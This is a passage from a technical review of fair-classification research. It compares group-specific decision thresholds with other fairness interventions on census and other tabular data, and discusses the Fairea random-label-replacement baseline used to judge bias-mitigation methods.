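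The sixth dataset was the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), where the task is to predict whether someone will use medical services at least ten times in a year. It has 49,075 records, fewer than a tenth as many as the smallest census task. Cruz and Hardt left out two other popular datasets, German credit and the ProPublica recidivism data. German credit is small, dates from the 1970s and does not reliably record a person's sex. Other researchers had found serious measurement problems in the recidivism data.

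### How the experiment worked

Cruz and Hardt tested five interventions, two of which are preprocessing methods. *Learned fair representations* re-encodes each person's data to hide group membership while keeping as much other information as possible. The *correlation remover* strips out correlations between the protected attribute and the other features.

The other three are inprocessing methods. *Exponentiated gradient* is Agarwal and colleagues' main method. *Grid search*, from the same paper, trains a model for each of many fixed penalty settings and keeps one of the models. FairGBM builds fairness constraints into the training of boosted trees.

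The four standard learners were boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The preprocessing methods and exponentiated gradient work with all four, grid search works with three, and FairGBM works only with boosted trees. Including the four learners on their own, this makes 20 pairings. Cruz and Hardt trained each with 50 randomly chosen hyperparameter settings, for 1,000 models per dataset.

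The protected attribute in the main census experiment was race, with four groups (White, Black, Asian and other). For each task, Cruz and Hardt used 60 percent of the records for training, 20 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing. They unprocessed all 1,000 models on the validation data and picked the most accurate one, regardless of its fairness. They then used the same validation data to compute group-specific thresholds for this model, increasing the slack in steps of 0.01 from zero to the model's unconstrained disparity. They evaluated the resulting versions and all 1,000 original models on the test set.

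They repeated the census experiment with only White and Black people, because the other methods should do best with fewer constraints to meet. Including one run on MEPS, this brought the total to 11 scenarios and 11,000 models. They measured uncertainty with the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the test data with replacement and recalculates the results for each one.

This design favours the rivals in that the threshold model had to be chosen on validation data, while the test results include all 1,000 rivals, so any that did well there by luck would count against thresholds. It may also favour thresholds, because they started from the best of 1,000 models while each rival pairing had only 50 tries. This made no difference on two tasks, income and public insurance, because the best model was an ordinary boosted-tree model that would have been found among that pairing's own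 50 tries.

The comparison also put two methods at a disadvantage. Learned fair representations was designed for demographic parity, but Cruz and Hardt measured equalized odds. Grid search was designed for two groups, and Agarwal and colleagues had warned that with four groups and equalized odds, the search would have to cover six dimensions and would be "prohibitively costly". The rerun with two groups removes the disadvantage for grid search but not for learned fair representations.

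### The result

In all 11 scenarios, the most accurate model with group-specific thresholds was at least as accurate as every other model at every level of disparity, within the 95 percent intervals. Of the other methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM had the best combinations of accuracy and fairness. The preprocessing methods did poorly. Learned fair representations could reach low disparities, but only with a large loss of accuracy.

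"Matched" here means that any difference between the two methods was too small to detect, so a rival may have had a small real advantage. On the census tasks, that advantage would have to be very small, because sampling error in a single model's accuracy is only about ±0.13 points on the income test set of about 320,000 people, and about ±0.24 points on even the smallest task. MEPS is weaker evidence because its test set has 15,675 people, which gives a sampling error of about ±0.54 points, and Cruz and Hardt report that their intervals were widest there.

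With two groups, the most accurate models for address changes and employment had disparities below one point before any correction. This left so little to correct that one method could hardly outperform another, and Cruz and Hardt advise against using those two tasks with two groups as fairness benchmarks. On the income task, the most accurate model had a disparity of 16 points with two groups and 38 with four. The main evidence therefore comes from the five scenarios with four groups and from the two-group income task.

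Thresholds also gave better control over disparity. Models trained with a fairness constraint varied widely in their final disparity, so a user who wants a five-point gap might have to train many models to get one. With thresholds, the user sets the allowed gap directly and can change it later without retraining.

### Training time

Setting group-specific thresholds added little to the base model's training time, and most of the extra time went into computing scores for the validation data. FairGBM also took only slightly longer than ordinary boosted trees, and the preprocessing methods stayed within the same order of magnitude. Exponentiated gradient took about 10 times as long as ordinary boosted trees on the income task. On the other datasets whose training times Cruz and Hardt describe, exponentiated gradient and grid search took 10 to 100 times as long.

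The whole study used 20,526 processor-hours, or about two weeks on a machine with 64 cores. The median time per model was 10 minutes, but the mean was 112 minutes because a minority of very slow runs accounted for most of the time.

Cruz and Hardt tried the same number of settings for every pairing, which favored the slow methods. With equal computing time, ordinary boosted trees could have tried at least ten times as many settings as exponentiated gradient. Even with this advantage, the slow methods did not produce a better combination of accuracy and fairness.

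### Where the most accurate scores came from

On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model came from a pairing that included a fairness intervention.

| Task | Most accurate model after unprocessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Boosted trees | 82.1% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Boosted trees | 80.8% |
| ACSMobility | Boosted trees with grid search | 77.0% |
| ACSEmployment | Boosted trees with correlation remover | 83.1% |
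| ACSTravelTime | Boosted trees with correlation remover | 71.3% |

Cruz and Hardt advise taking the best unconstrained model available and setting group-specific thresholds on it. On these three tasks, that model was a fairness-trained model with its original decisions undone. A team that trained only ordinary models would have started from slightly less accurate scores, and thresholds on those scores might not have matched every competing method. Teams with enough computing time therefore have a reason to include fairness interventions in their search.

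Pairings with an intervention came first on three of the five tasks, which is no sign that fairness training generally improves scores. Six of the 20 pairings used boosted trees, and one of these, with learned fair representations, lost too much accuracy to compete. Four of the other five included an intervention, so if all five were equally good, a pairing with an intervention would come first on four out of five tasks on average.

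It also doesn't show that the interventions made better use of their scores. When grid search or the correlation remover produced the most accurate scores, thresholds on those scores still matched or beat the methods' own decisions. Cruz and Hardt conclude that in such cases the method helped by making predictions more accurate. They suggest that extra computing time may be one reason, and cite other work in which fairness constraints helped models learn from mislabeled data.

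If fairness training and thresholds each contributed something different, combining them should beat either one alone. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) tested this on ACSIncome and on ENEM, a dataset from Brazil's national school exam. It trained models with a fairness method until their disparity fell below a set level, then used postprocessing to reduce it further. The combination did slightly better in some cases, but it generally performed between the two methods on their own.

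### Later tests on the same data

Cruz and Hardt tested only equalized odds and only yes-or-no decisions. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, ran ten methods, including Cruz and Hardt's thresholds, on the same five census tasks and varied both the fairness criterion and the type of output. Their base model was a neural network.

The most detailed results are for the public insurance task, where the network with no intervention was 78.8 percent accurate. One test considered sex, age and race separately and required every group's positive-decision rate to be within 10 percent of the overall rate. Only group-specific thresholds, with 77.5 percent accuracy, and exponentiated gradient, with 49.6 percent, met this limit. When the limit was 30 percent, the same two methods met it, with accuracies of 78.3 and 72.3 percent. At 50 percent, most methods met it, and nearly all of those were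 about as accurate as the original network.

This extends the result to demographic parity, but exponentiated gradient was a weak comparison here. It lost more than six points of accuracy even at the loosest limit, whereas Cruz and Hardt had found it among the best interventions, so it may have suited this setup poorly. Some of the eight methods that missed the stricter limits might also have met them at fairness strengths that Defrance and colleagues did not try.

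Thresholds did much worse when the output was a score. Defrance and colleagues measured how often a model ranks a random person with public insurance above a random person without it. The original network did so 81.2 percent of the time. One inprocessing method kept that figure while meeting every fairness limit, but thresholds lowered it to between 68 and 70 percent. Thresholds produce only a yes or a no, so they cannot rank two people who get the same answer. This doesn't matter if the decision is automatic, but thresholds do not provide a fairer score for a loan officer who will see the scores and make the decision.

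Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, compared the three kinds of intervention on artificial records generated from four real datasets, with noise added to protect privacy. One dataset was the Utah portion of ACSIncome, with 16,337 people. Postprocessing tended to give the most stable balance of accuracy and fairness as the amount of noise changed. Exponentiated gradient stayed close to the untreated model's accuracy but reduced disparities less. Because the two methods left different levels of disparity, these results alone do not show which loses less accuracy for the same reduction in disparity.

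New methods are still published without thresholds among their main comparisons. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) proposed FairTFM, a pretrained model that can make predictions for a new table of data without further training. They tested it on 120 versions of the census tasks, covering eight states and three protected attributes. Compared with the strongest standard pretrained model, it reduced disparities by 32 to 75 percent and accuracy by 2 to 11 percent. Their main comparisons with other fairness methods used exponentiated gradient, the correlation remover and learned fair representations, three of the five interventions that thresholds had matched or beaten.

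Kenfack and colleagues ran exponentiated gradient at many levels of slack, which avoids one of the two old errors. But they built it on logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees, so comparing it with FairTFM mixes the effect of the fairness method with that of the base model. A separate comparison between FairTFM and an ordinary model of the same design isolates the effect of the fairness training. FairTFM also makes its predictions without knowing a person's group, so group-specific thresholds could not replace it where that information is missing. Including them would still show how much accuracy is lost without that information.

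## Where the threshold result holds and where it may not

Cruz and Hardt tested five interventions on six datasets. A theorem from 2016 covers every method that uses the same data, but only if the base model's scores are close to the best possible. The reach of the result therefore depends on when scores are that good and on whether a decision-maker may use group-specific thresholds.

### What the theorem guarantees

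Hardt and colleagues start from an ideal score that they call *Bayes optimal*. For each combination of recorded features and group, it equals the true share of such people who repay. If 70 percent of the applicants with a certain combination repay, all of them get a score of 0.7, so any decision based on the score will still be wrong for some of them.

The proof shows how to imitate any rival method with this score. Suppose the rival uses every detail of the application and approves 40 percent of the group B applicants whose ideal score is 0.7. Among these applicants, the details no longer help tell repayers from defaulters, because the score already takes them into account. A lender who approved a random 40 percent of them would expect to approve as many repayers and as many defaulters as the rival. Repeating this for every score in both groups reproduces all the rival's error rates. Those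 rates lie in each group's ROC hull, so thresholds do at least as well, if the lender randomizes between two of them where necessary.

The argument applies to any criterion that depends only on people's outcomes, groups and decisions. That includes demographic parity, and equalized odds with slack.

Real scores are only estimates, so Hardt and colleagues also bounded the loss from using an imperfect one. For exact equalized odds,

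loss with thresholds ≤ lowest possible loss + 2√2 *d*

Among people in the same group with the same outcome, such as group B's repayers, the share who score above a given cut-off may differ between the real score and the ideal one. The largest such difference across all groups, outcomes and cut-offs is *d*. If every wrong decision counts equally and *d* is 0.01, thresholds lose at most 2.8 percentage points of accuracy. This is a weak guarantee because published methods often differ by less than a point. To guarantee a loss below a tenth of a point, *d* would have to be below 0.0004. The real loss may be much smaller than the bound, but only experiments can show that.

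Cruz and Hardt suggest that boosted trees on tabular data produce scores that are "likely close to Bayes optimal", which would explain their result. This is plausible for large census tables, because boosted trees can represent complicated interactions between features, their usual training objective rewards accurate probabilities, and hundreds of thousands of records make them less likely to fit chance patterns. It is still a conjecture, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Logistic regression clearly falls short of Bayes optimal on census income, where it trailed the trees by 2.6 points. The trees may also fall short, since on three of the five census tasks the most accurate scores came from trees combined with a fairness intervention.

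### How a base model can lose what thresholds need

In the counterexample by Woodworth and colleagues, a yes-or-no model relies on group membership, which predicts the outcome correctly 90 percent of the time, and ignores a feature that does so 80 percent of the time. Its output therefore contains no useful information for postprocessing. The table shows the Bayes-optimal score for the same people, assuming that the feature is unrelated to group membership among repayers and among defaulters.

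| Group | Feature | Share of applicants | Chance of repaying | One cut-off at 0.5 | Cut-offs of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Favourable | 37% | 97% | Approve | Approve |
| A | Unfavourable | 13% | 69% | Approve | Refuse |
| B | Favourable | 13% | 31% | Refuse | Approve |
| B | Unfavourable | 37% | 3% | Refuse | Refuse |

With the two cut-offs, the decision follows the feature, which is the fair rule that Woodworth and colleagues contrasted with postprocessing. Their example violates the premise that the base model supplies a probability. The model's yes-or-no output is the most accurate one possible, but it does not distinguish a probability of 97 percent from one of 69 percent. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) likewise distinguishes correcting finished decisions from correcting the ideal score.

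Their other example is harder to answer because the model does output a score. The model is linear, may use only one input, and minimises squared error. Group membership gives an error of 0.09 and the feature gives 0.16, so the model uses group membership. After correction, everyone gets the same score and the error is 0.25, although a fair model with an error of 0.16 was available. The original score is the best this type of model can produce, but the data allow a better one.

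A lender could avoid this problem by leaving group membership out of the base model and using it only to set thresholds. The model would then use the feature. But the problem would return if another input closely tracked group membership. Every model learned from limited data is also restricted to some extent. Cruz and Hardt infer from their results that such cases did not arise in their datasets, but that inference may not hold for a short scorecard or a small dataset.

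Woodworth and colleagues proved that finding the best fair classifier during training is computationally hard in general, and the procedure they proposed still ends with a postprocessing step.

### Five interventions out of hundreds of papers

Cruz and Hardt wrote that the 2016 method had "launched hundreds of papers" that claimed to improve on it, but they tested only five interventions, partly because few of the others had ready-to-use software. Methods with such software are not a random sample, so the experiment alone cannot rule out that some untested method does better.

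The theorem shows that when the base score is nearly ideal, no method using the same features, tested or untested, can beat thresholds by much. An untested method could still win by producing better scores, but unprocessing would then reveal those scores, and thresholds could be applied to them. This argument is weakest where scores are furthest from ideal, as they may be for small datasets, images and text.

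Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested *OxonFair*, a software toolkit that sets one threshold per group, on text. They compared it with five other methods, using the language model BERT to detect hate speech and toxic comments. On Twitter posts grouped by the author's gender, thresholds gave 89.0 percent accuracy and a gap of 6.0 points in true positive rates. The next smallest gap was 13.2 points, from a method that penalised the gap during training and had 89.1 percent accuracy. On comments grouped by religion, thresholds gave 86.2 percent accuracy and a gap of 0.8 points. The next smallest gap was 3.7 points, from a method with 85.5 percent accuracy.

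Those comparisons used each person's recorded group. Delaney and colleagues also warn that toxic posts were so scarce that some estimates were unstable. On tabular data, they found their threshold-based toolkit largely comparable to Agarwal and colleagues' method.

### Decisions that depend on group membership

A lender that sets different cut-offs for two groups can approve one applicant and refuse another with the same score. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics. Courts distinguish *disparate treatment* from *disparate impact*. Disparate treatment includes decisions based openly on such a characteristic or intentionally on a stand-in for it, while disparate impact is unjustified harm from a rule that looks neutral. Group-specific thresholds reduce unequal impact by treating people differently according to their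 group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also barred employers from using different cut-off scores by race, color, religion, sex or national origin on employment-related tests.

Many inprocessing methods use group membership only during training. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argued that this largely fails to avoid the difficulty. If the other features reveal a person's group, a flexible enough model can infer the group and base its decisions on it. Lipton and colleagues consider such a model no less legally suspect than one that uses group membership openly.

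If the features reveal the group only partly, the model favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates, with hair length included as an irrelevant feature. Past hiring had depended only on work experience, and men had more of it. A model trained with Zafar and colleagues' method to equalise hiring rates favoured candidates with long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years' experience because their hair was short, and it accepted less experienced men with long hair.

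They also proved that thresholds are at least as accurate as any group-blind rule that selects the same share of each group. Once those shares are fixed, the most accurate rule selects the people in each group with the highest probability of a good outcome, as thresholds do. The proof assumes that these probabilities are known. It concerns positive-decision rates, so it complements Cruz and Hardt's result on error rates.

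Lipton and colleagues compared thresholds with Zafar's method on five public datasets, holding accuracy at the level Zafar's method had reached. On the income dataset, the disadvantaged group's positive-decision rate was 29 percent of the other group's under Zafar's method and 53 percent under thresholds. On the dataset of employees leaving a company, the figures were 69 and 100 percent.

These points weaken the legal case for the competing methods, but they do not make group-specific thresholds lawful. Lipton and colleagues themselves describe the legal status of such unequal treatment as debated. Where the law forbids using group membership in a decision, these thresholds cannot be used, and the useful comparison is among methods that do not use it.

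Sometimes the obstacle to setting thresholds by group is that people's groups are unknown, not that the law forbids it. Delaney and colleagues' toolkit can predict each person's group with a second classifier and set thresholds for the predicted groups. On the Twitter posts this kept most of the benefit, with 88.5 percent accuracy and a gap of 8.5 points. On the comments grouped by religion it did no better than a penalty during training, with 85.0 percent accuracy and a gap of 3.8 points. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) adapts postprocessing to group labels deliberately scrambled for privacy. Thresholds based on predicted groups are also open to Lipton's objection, since a woman whose record looks like a man's gets the men's cut-off.

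### Lotteries at exact equality

Satisfying equalized odds exactly may require a lottery, which can give two people from the same group with the same score different decisions. Hardt and colleagues explain that a lottery is needed when the groups' ROC curves meet only at the ends, where the lender refuses or approves everyone, or at a point with poor accuracy. Equal opportunity, which constrains only the true positive rate, needs no lottery if the curves are continuous.

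Slack reduces the need for randomization. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, a slack of five points removed it entirely, but in the two-group example in the previous section, the same slack still left a sixth of one group's applications to a lottery. A lender can also avoid randomization by using one fixed threshold per group, as Delaney and colleagues' toolkit normally does, though Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that Cruz and Hardt's randomized version is better for equalized odds.

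Demanding exact equality makes little sense in small samples. Woodworth and colleagues give the example of two people with a positive outcome in one group and three in the other. Without randomization, the first group's true positive rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, and the second's can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, so the rates match only if the model approves all five people or none of them. Agarwal and colleagues' method also uses randomization, since it produces a random mixture of models, so this is not a weakness specific to thresholds.

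### Aims other than equal error rates

Cruz and Hardt leave open whether anyone should equalise error rates. Similar methods can handle other criteria that depend only on outcomes, groups and decisions. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) choose a point in each group's ROC hull to satisfy several criteria approximately at once. On the ProPublica recidivism and census income data, they combined demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, which requires positive predictions to be correct equally often in every group. They report that accuracy fell by nearly the smallest amount possible.

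Such criteria cannot capture why a score differs between groups. Hardt and colleagues showed this with two constructed cases. In one, the most accurate score combines a person's financial record with race or a stand-in for it, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the most accurate score is wealth alone, which differs by race. Many people would call the first profiling and judge the second differently. Yet the outcomes, groups and scores have the same joint distribution in both cases, so thresholds make the same correction to both. In-processing methods designed to meet these criteria have the same limitation.

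*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that enforcing parity today may cause long-term harm, which the usual metrics don't measure. A decision-maker worried about such harm needs evidence about what happens after the decisions, and neither the theorem nor the census experiment provides any.

### Fairness as a separate step

Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, tested whether an inprocessing method performs worse when its fairness part is applied after training. They used adversarial debiasing, in which a second model, the adversary, learns to predict each person's group from the main model's predictions. The main model learns to predict accurately while making the adversary fail.

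Their alternative, the *fairness adjuster*, first trains ordinary boosted trees. It then trains a second model, without using the true outcomes, to correct the scores, keeping them close to the originals while making the adversary fail. Eberhard and colleagues proved that the two approaches give identical models for ordinary linear regression with a convex fairness penalty. For boosted trees, they ran five-fold cross-validation with 50 random seeds.

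| Dataset | Accuracy with no intervention | Adversarial debiasing | Fairness adjuster |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 70.55% | 69.80% | 69.77% |
| Adult | 80.36% | 78.02% | 77.95% |
| ProPublica recidivism | 66.29% | 65.88% | 65.84% |

Both methods brought the ratio of the groups' positive-decision rates to between 1.00 and 1.05. This is demographic parity, although Eberhard and colleagues call it equalized odds.

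The near-identical accuracies are weaker evidence on two of the datasets. In German credit, 70 percent of people are good risks, so approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate than either method and would have satisfied demographic parity exactly. On Adult, predicting a low income for everyone is about 76 percent accurate, only two points below either method. The recidivism data are the best evidence that the fairness step can be left until after training.

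The adjuster also uses all of a person's features, so it can make corrections that thresholds cannot. Eberhard and colleagues did not include group-specific thresholds in the comparison. Their results support separating fairness from the main training, but do not show whether thresholds would have been enough.

### Thresholds in eight domains

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, reported both successes and failures for thresholds. The study applied Fairlearn's threshold tool to data on criminal justice, income, law school, consumer loans, agricultural loans, healthcare and education, plus a benchmark collection. The base models were logistic regression, boosted trees and, in five of the eight evaluations, random forests, for a total of 21 combinations of model and dataset.

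When Narla required demographic parity, thresholds narrowed the gap in positive-decision rates in 9 of the 14 combinations where it had started above 20 points. They widened the gap in 3 of the 4 combinations where it had started below 5 points. Two of the eight evaluations used the same law school data. Counting those data only once changes the first result from 9 of 14 to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which evaluation is kept.

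Narla then rechecked the five failures among the large gaps. For four of them, Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. For the fifth, Narla chose the thresholds on records that were not used to train the model.

| Dataset and model | Gap before and after, original design | Gap before and after, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Recidivism, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 points | 38.5 → 18.7 points |
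| Recidivism, random forest | 56.8 → 71.4 | 20.2 → 16.3 |
| Census income, logistic regression | 30.1 → 34.8 | 30.1 → 11.4 |
| Census income, boosted trees | 30.2 → 37.3 | 30.2 → 7.8 |
| Student results, random forest | 23.5 → 36.3 | 23.5 → 0.7 |

All five failures became improvements. The recidivism test data had included only one Native American defendant, so that group's positive-decision rate could only be 0 or 100 percent. The forest trained on the student data failed because Narla trained every model with default hyperparameters, and the forest classified all of its training records correctly. Thresholds chosen on those same records were a poor guide to new people. Cruz and Hardt avoided this by choosing thresholds on separate validation data.

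The default settings don't otherwise favour either side, because Narla compared each model with its own corrected version. But the correction also changed the objective, which is a more serious problem. The original models used the standard cut-off, while the threshold tool maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. When few borrowers default, maximising balanced accuracy leads to many more predictions of default.

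In the agricultural loan data, for example, boosted trees originally predicted default for about 2 percent of each type of business, which left little room for a gap between types. With thresholds, they predicted it for 16 to 19 percent, although only 5 percent defaulted. The gap grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points, but the ratio of the partnerships' rate to the corporations' rate went from 0.65 to 1.04, much closer to equality. This dataset supplied two of the three cases in which thresholds widened a small gap. Narla acknowledges that separating the effect of the fairness constraint from that of the new objective would require a model that maximises balanced accuracy without the constraint, which the study did not include. The harm may come largely from the new objective, since a lender who kept the original one and allowed a slack of five points would have had no reason to change these decisions.

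Narla also noticed that identical runs gave different results, because Fairlearn's tool makes some decisions at random and has no fixed random seed unless the user supplies one. Narla set the seed in all 22 places where the code used the tool, so the published figures are reproducible. However, they all come from a single seed, so they don't show how much the results vary by chance.

The study compares thresholds only with doing nothing, so it neither supports nor contradicts Cruz and Hardt's ranking of methods. It shows that, in practice, thresholds need large enough groups, fresh data and a suitable objective.

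### The older view persists

Delaney and colleagues accepted Cruz and Hardt's method as the stronger choice for equalized odds within months of its appearance at ICLR. Others still hold the view that Woodworth and colleagues argued for in 2017. In a doctoral thesis dated June 2026, Ferrara writes that inprocessing methods "typically achieve the most optimal mathematical trade-off between utility and fairness", because they pursue both goals during training. Ferrara makes this claim in a background chapter and cites no evidence for it. One thesis cannot show how common the view is, but a specialist still presented it as standard knowledge two years after the census experiment.

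## Random label replacement as a baseline in software engineering research

Group-specific thresholds are a hard baseline for a fairness intervention to beat. Software engineering researchers, who treat unfair decisions as a kind of software defect, often use a much easier one. *Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares interventions with replacing a randomly chosen share of a trained model's predictions with one fixed label. The 12 widely studied methods it tested failed to beat this baseline in 49 percent of cases.

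### How random replacement sets a minimum

Overwriting predictions at random narrows the gap between groups because the people it affects all get the same answer, whatever their group. If the procedure overwrites a share *q* of the predictions, the expected results are

accuracy = (1 − *q*)*A* + *qC*

gap = (1 − *q*)*G*

where *A* and *G* are the original model's accuracy and gap, and *C* is the accuracy of giving everyone the fixed label. The second formula works for gaps in positive-decision rates, true positive rates and false positive rates.

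Suppose a model is 80 percent accurate with a demographic parity gap of 0.20, and giving everyone the same label is 60 percent accurate with no gap. Replacing a random half of the model's predictions with that label gives an expected accuracy of 70 percent and an expected gap of 0.10. An intervention that reaches a gap of 0.10 with 68 percent accuracy does worse than random replacement, and one that reaches it with 75 percent accuracy does better. Replacing other fractions of the predictions gives the other points on a straight line between the original model and the constant prediction.

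Researchers estimate the baseline by overwriting 10 percent of predictions, then 20 percent, and so on up to 100, and averaging over many runs. Hort's code repository for *Fairea* includes results for replacing predictions with always the negative label, always the positive label, or a random label. Later studies use whichever label is more common in the data, which makes the baseline harder to beat than the other fixed label would, because the common label is right more often.

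The original model and the line divide the possible results into five regions. The examples below use the same model as before.

| Region | Change from the original model | Example: accuracy and gap |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | More accurate, smaller gap | 81%, 0.15 |
| Good trade-off | Less accurate, smaller gap, above the line | 75%, 0.10 |
| Poor trade-off | Less accurate, smaller gap, below the line | 68%, 0.10 |
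| Inverted trade-off | More accurate, larger gap | 82%, 0.25 |
| Lose-lose | Less accurate, larger gap | 78%, 0.23 |

Fairea also scores results in the "good" region by how far they are from the line. It draws one segment from the result straight down to the line and another straight across to it, then computes the area between the segments and the line. For the intervention with 75 percent accuracy, this area is a triangle five accuracy points high and 0.05 wide.

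The test doesn't work for some fairness measures, such as the difference in error rates between groups. The lender in the first section had error rates of 16 percent for group A and 25 percent for group B, a difference of 9 points. If it approved everyone, it would be wrong for 40 percent of A and 60 percent of B, and the difference would grow to 20 points. Overwriting predictions can therefore make both fairness and accuracy worse, which leaves no trade-off between them to compare an intervention against.

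### How often published methods fell short

The 49 percent in the original study combines two kinds of failure. In 15 percent of cases, the method reduced the gap but lost more accuracy than random label replacement would have. In 34 percent, it lowered accuracy and widened the gap. The study compared accuracy with two gaps, demographic parity and the average odds difference, which averages the gaps in true and false positive rates.

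Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a larger version of the test in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*. They tested 12 methods, some with several settings, for a total of 17 variants, on eight tasks from five datasets: Adult, German credit, the ProPublica recidivism data, a bank's marketing records and a medical survey. They used seven base models, four of them neural networks, and repeated each combination 50 times. Five of their 11 performance measures and three of their four fairness measures suited the Fairea test, which gave 15 pairs of measures.

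On average, 25 percent of cases were lose-lose. The methods differed greatly, as the best and worst variants show.

| Variant | Win-win or good | Lose-lose |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 77% | 12% |
| Calibrated equalized odds, weighted version | 13% | 68% |

Reweighting changes only the weights of the training examples, while calibrated equalized odds is a postprocessing method that changes some of the model's decisions at random.

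The first draft of the study, *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Software Fairness* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), used only three base models and a slightly different set of measures. In that draft, 26 percent of cases were lose-lose and 11 percent were poor trade-offs. The remaining 63 percent included inverted results, so not all of them beat the baseline. Nine of the 17 variants had a win-win or good result in more than half of their cases.

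Some failures arose because Chen and colleagues judged methods by measures the methods did not target. One postprocessing method, reject option classification, changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the other group. The version aimed at demographic parity was lose-lose in 1.3 percent of cases on that measure, but in 22.6 percent on the average odds difference. The version aimed at average odds was lose-lose in 17.3 percent of cases even on its own target.

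Chance also explains some of the failures. Chen and colleagues counted each run as a separate case and compared it with a line averaged over many runs. Because each run uses a new random split of the data, a method that changed nothing would have below-average accuracy about half the time and an above-average gap about half the time. If the two varied independently, the method would be lose-lose in about 25 percent of cases and win-win or good in between 25 and 50 percent, depending on the slope of the line.

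The overall lose-lose rate of 25 percent is therefore hard to interpret, although chance cannot explain a rate of 68 percent. The study's significance tests are better evidence, because they compare all 50 runs with and without the method. Accuracy fell significantly in 66 percent of the combinations of method, task and base model, while the demographic parity gap shrank significantly in 59 percent and the average odds difference in 50 percent.

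How hard the baseline is to beat also depends on the dataset. Methods did worst on the bank data, where 87.3 percent of customers turned down the product. Predicting a refusal for everyone is therefore 87.3 percent accurate, so if a model is 90 percent accurate, random label replacement can remove the whole gap while lowering accuracy by 2.7 points. In the recidivism data, only 54.5 percent of people have the more common outcome, so random replacement lowers accuracy far more and is easier to beat.

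Chen and colleagues ran the classical base models at their software's default settings, so the study does not show how the methods would compare with a tuned baseline. Fairway, which removes ambiguous training examples and then searches for settings that balance accuracy and fairness, came first most often, but only in 30 percent of scenarios. In the draft, Fairway came first in 18 percent, and the average-odds version of reject option classification led with 29 percent. Because the ranking changed this much between two versions of the study, it is a weak basis for choosing a method.

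### A recent method that passes

Researchers still use the random label replacement baseline to show that new methods work. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, December 2025) proposed correlation tuning, a preprocessing method that changes the training data. It relabels some members of the advantaged group who had a good outcome as members of the other group, until recorded group and outcome are no longer correlated.

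In the lender's data, 60 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B would repay. The method would relabel 20 of A's repayers as members of B, leaving A with 40 repayers and 40 defaulters, and B with 60 of each. Half of each group would then repay, so group membership alone would no longer help the model predict repayment. A second version of the method searches for the number of people to relabel, using a score that combines accuracy and fairness.

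Xiao and colleagues tested both versions on ten tasks, with six types of base model and the same 15 pairs of measures. The simple version beat the baseline in 79.2 percent of cases and the search version in 79.9 percent. MirrorFair, the best of five rival methods, beat it in 76.7 percent. MirrorFair trains a second model on data with everyone's group switched and combines its predictions with the original model's.

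In one result on the Adult dataset, logistic regression was 82 percent accurate, with a 17-point gap between men and women in the rate of positive predictions. The search version reduced the gap to 6 points with 81 percent accuracy. To reach the same gap, random replacement would have had to overwrite about 65 percent of predictions, lowering accuracy to about 78 percent, roughly three points below the search version.

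The new method was compared with five others, but not with reweighting, which dates from 2011 and beat the random-replacement baseline in 77 percent of cases in both the Fairea study and Chen and colleagues' study. The new method's 79 percent is not directly comparable with that figure because the datasets and base models differ. Running reweighting on the same ten tasks would have shown whether the new method improves on one that is more than a decade older.

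### Why beating the line proves little

An intervention that loses to random replacement has no practical use for the measures tested. Passing the test shows only that a method discards less information than random replacement does. In the earlier example with two equally large groups, thresholds with a slack of 0.05 were 72.5 percent accurate. Random replacement reaches the same disparity with 62.5 percent accuracy, so a method with 65 percent accuracy would pass the test and still be 7.5 percentage points less accurate than thresholds.

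A method can also pass by levelling down, which means closing a gap by making results worse for one group without helping anyone. The lender in the first section could close its equalized odds gap this way and still be 72.5 percent accurate. Giving everyone the same answer would also close the gap, but with only 50 percent accuracy, so the lender's change would count as a good trade-off under Fairea.

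Random replacement does have one advantage over thresholds as a baseline, which is that it never uses a person's group.

### Which groups gain and which lose

The Fairea test combines everyone into one accuracy figure and one gap, so it cannot show who is made worse off when the gap shrinks. A team again led by Chen examined this in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, published in August 2025. They tested eight methods, including reweighting, MirrorFair and equalized odds postprocessing, on 44 tasks. Each task combined one of four base models with a dataset and one or two protected attributes, and the team ran each method 20 times per task.

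Thirty-two of the tasks involved a single protected attribute, which gave 256 combinations of method and task. The table shows how often each group's rates changed significantly.

| Rate | Advantaged group: fell | Advantaged group: rose | Disadvantaged group: rose | Disadvantaged group: fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive decisions | 52.0% | 7.4% | 64.1% | 3.1% |
| True positives | 50.8% | 7.4% | 55.5% | 4.3% |
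| False positives | 45.7% | 6.6% | 60.9% | 2.7% |

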